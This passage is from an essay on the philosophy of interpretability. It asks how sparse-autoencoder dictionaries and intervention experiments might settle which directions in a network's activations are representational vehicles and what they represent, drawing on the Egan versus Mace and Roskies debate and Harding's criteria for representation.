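If several dictionaries fit the activations about equally well, we have to choose vehicles as well as contents. Suppose that each activation in the network with three colours and three shapes is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, so there are nine possible activations. Any set of these activations could count as a vehicle that occurs whenever the network's activation is in the set. Leaving out the empty set and the set of all nine, there are 510 such vehicles, and each makes some condition on colour and shape certain. For example, one occurs only for blue squares and red circles. Finding a vehicle that fits a condition perfectly is therefore not significant by itself.

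Requiring a vehicle to be a direction with a cutoff excludes that example. If the readings for a blue square and a red circle were both above the cutoff, and those for a blue circle and a red square were not, the first pair would have a higher total reading than the second. But each total is the sum of the contributions of blue, red, square and circle, so the totals must be equal. The requirement still allows vehicles for "blue", "square", "blue square" and "blue or square".

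If we prefer the six-item dictionary because "blue" and "square" seem more natural contents than "blue square", we are using the naturalness of the contents to choose the vehicles. We cannot then use the vehicles to explain why the contents are natural. That would be like choosing B as the vehicle in the garden because it fits "dog", then claiming that this choice explains why the content is "dog".

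Philosophers of neuroscience have debated a similar worry about the brain. Egan argues in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that vehicles, the structures that carry out a computation, are real, but that what we say they represent depends partly on our explanatory purposes. According to *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, which defends the explanatory role of content against her, scientists choose from the many things that covary with a state the one that best serves their communicative aims. On this view, biologists can cope with the many conditions a state makes more probable because there is no further fact about which one is the content.

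Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, reply that realism about vehicles does not fit with pragmatism about content. Experimenters look for neural signals that correlate with some variable, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat that variable as the content. They then revise the content, the supposed function and the vehicle together. They may decide, for example, that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's activity rather than its rate, or a whole population rather than one cell. If content is needed to identify the vehicles, it cannot be an optional comment on an already complete theory. Mace and Roskies suggest that we may end up being pragmatists about both vehicles and content.

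In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the variables are objective facts that help determine content, not content itself. A provisional description of content can help researchers find a vehicle without being essential to it. For example, researchers might first suppose that certain cells represent edges, then work out exactly what activates the cells and revise the description.

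Training a sparse autoencoder can find vehicles without anyone assigning contents, because the loss measures only accuracy and sparsity. This seems to favour Egan, but the loss does not determine the dictionary size or the strength of the sparsity penalty. When researchers choose between designs by how interpretable the latents look, they do what Mace and Roskies describe.

I think Egan is right that how we discover a vehicle does not determine whether it is real. But we can't choose between the two dictionaries by asking whether their directions are real, because the directions in both exist in the same space, and the activations vary along all of them. We need to know which directions the network uses as units. Paulo and Belrose avoid this question by describing a dictionary as a pragmatically useful way to divide up the activations, which is close to the pragmatism about vehicles that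 Mace and Roskies expect.

### Whether use can settle both

A more ambitious proposal is that the way later parts of the network use the activations determines both the vehicle and its content. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The first criterion alone would bring back the trivialization problem, so avoiding it depends mostly on the other two.

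Researchers test how a network uses an activation by removing its component along some direction, or replacing that component with the one from another input, and seeing how the output changes. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for "short", the network's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 on its internal scale of scores, while switching off any other latent changed the preference by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that indicates an initial S. So a latent that seems to mean "short" also supplies the first letter for spelling.

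Interventions can also show that a dictionary has assigned too many latents to something the network barely uses. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary in which 593 latents clustered around one direction because activations varied widely along it. Replacing the component along this direction with one from other inputs hardly changed the output after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the network's behaviour assigned the direction only two latents.

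The way a network uses its activations may favour a vehicle that is not a single direction. In two language models, the days of the week lie around a circle in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position on this circle with another's, and reproduced most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation. The network then behaves as if the text had mentioned a different day, as we would expect if the activation now misrepresented the day. But the circle could also result from compressing several correlated features, so the experiment does not prove that the network computes with it.

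Intervening on a direction shows that what follows depends on it, but not which of several correlated properties, such as cats or whiskers, it represents. Shi and colleagues mention a neuron in a small language model that responds to French text. Removing it raises the model's prediction loss by 8%, but the neuron could represent either that the text so far is in French or that the next word will be, since its activation raises the probability of both.

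We also cannot always use interventions to choose between dictionaries. To change a blue square into a red square, we can switch off "blue" and switch on "red" in the six-item dictionary, or switch off "blue square" and switch on "red square" in the nine-item one. Both edits produce the same activation, so the rest of the network must respond identically.

A better test is how the network handles new combinations. Suppose its training data contained no green triangles. Researchers could construct an activation for one by adding the directions for "green" and "triangle". If later units correctly identified the colour, that would be good evidence that they detect colour separately from shape. A dictionary containing only the eight familiar combinations would not predict this result.

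Even then, something has to determine which response is correct. Removing a direction from an untrained network can also change its output, but the change is not a mistake, because the network has not learned to do anything. The criterion of misrepresentation therefore depends on a standard of success, which a theory based on function would take from training. With that standard, use can rule out many vehicles and many contents, but more than one vehicle may remain. If one later unit responded to anything blue, another responded only to blue squares, and both helped the network succeed, the network would be using "blue" and "blue square" at the same time.
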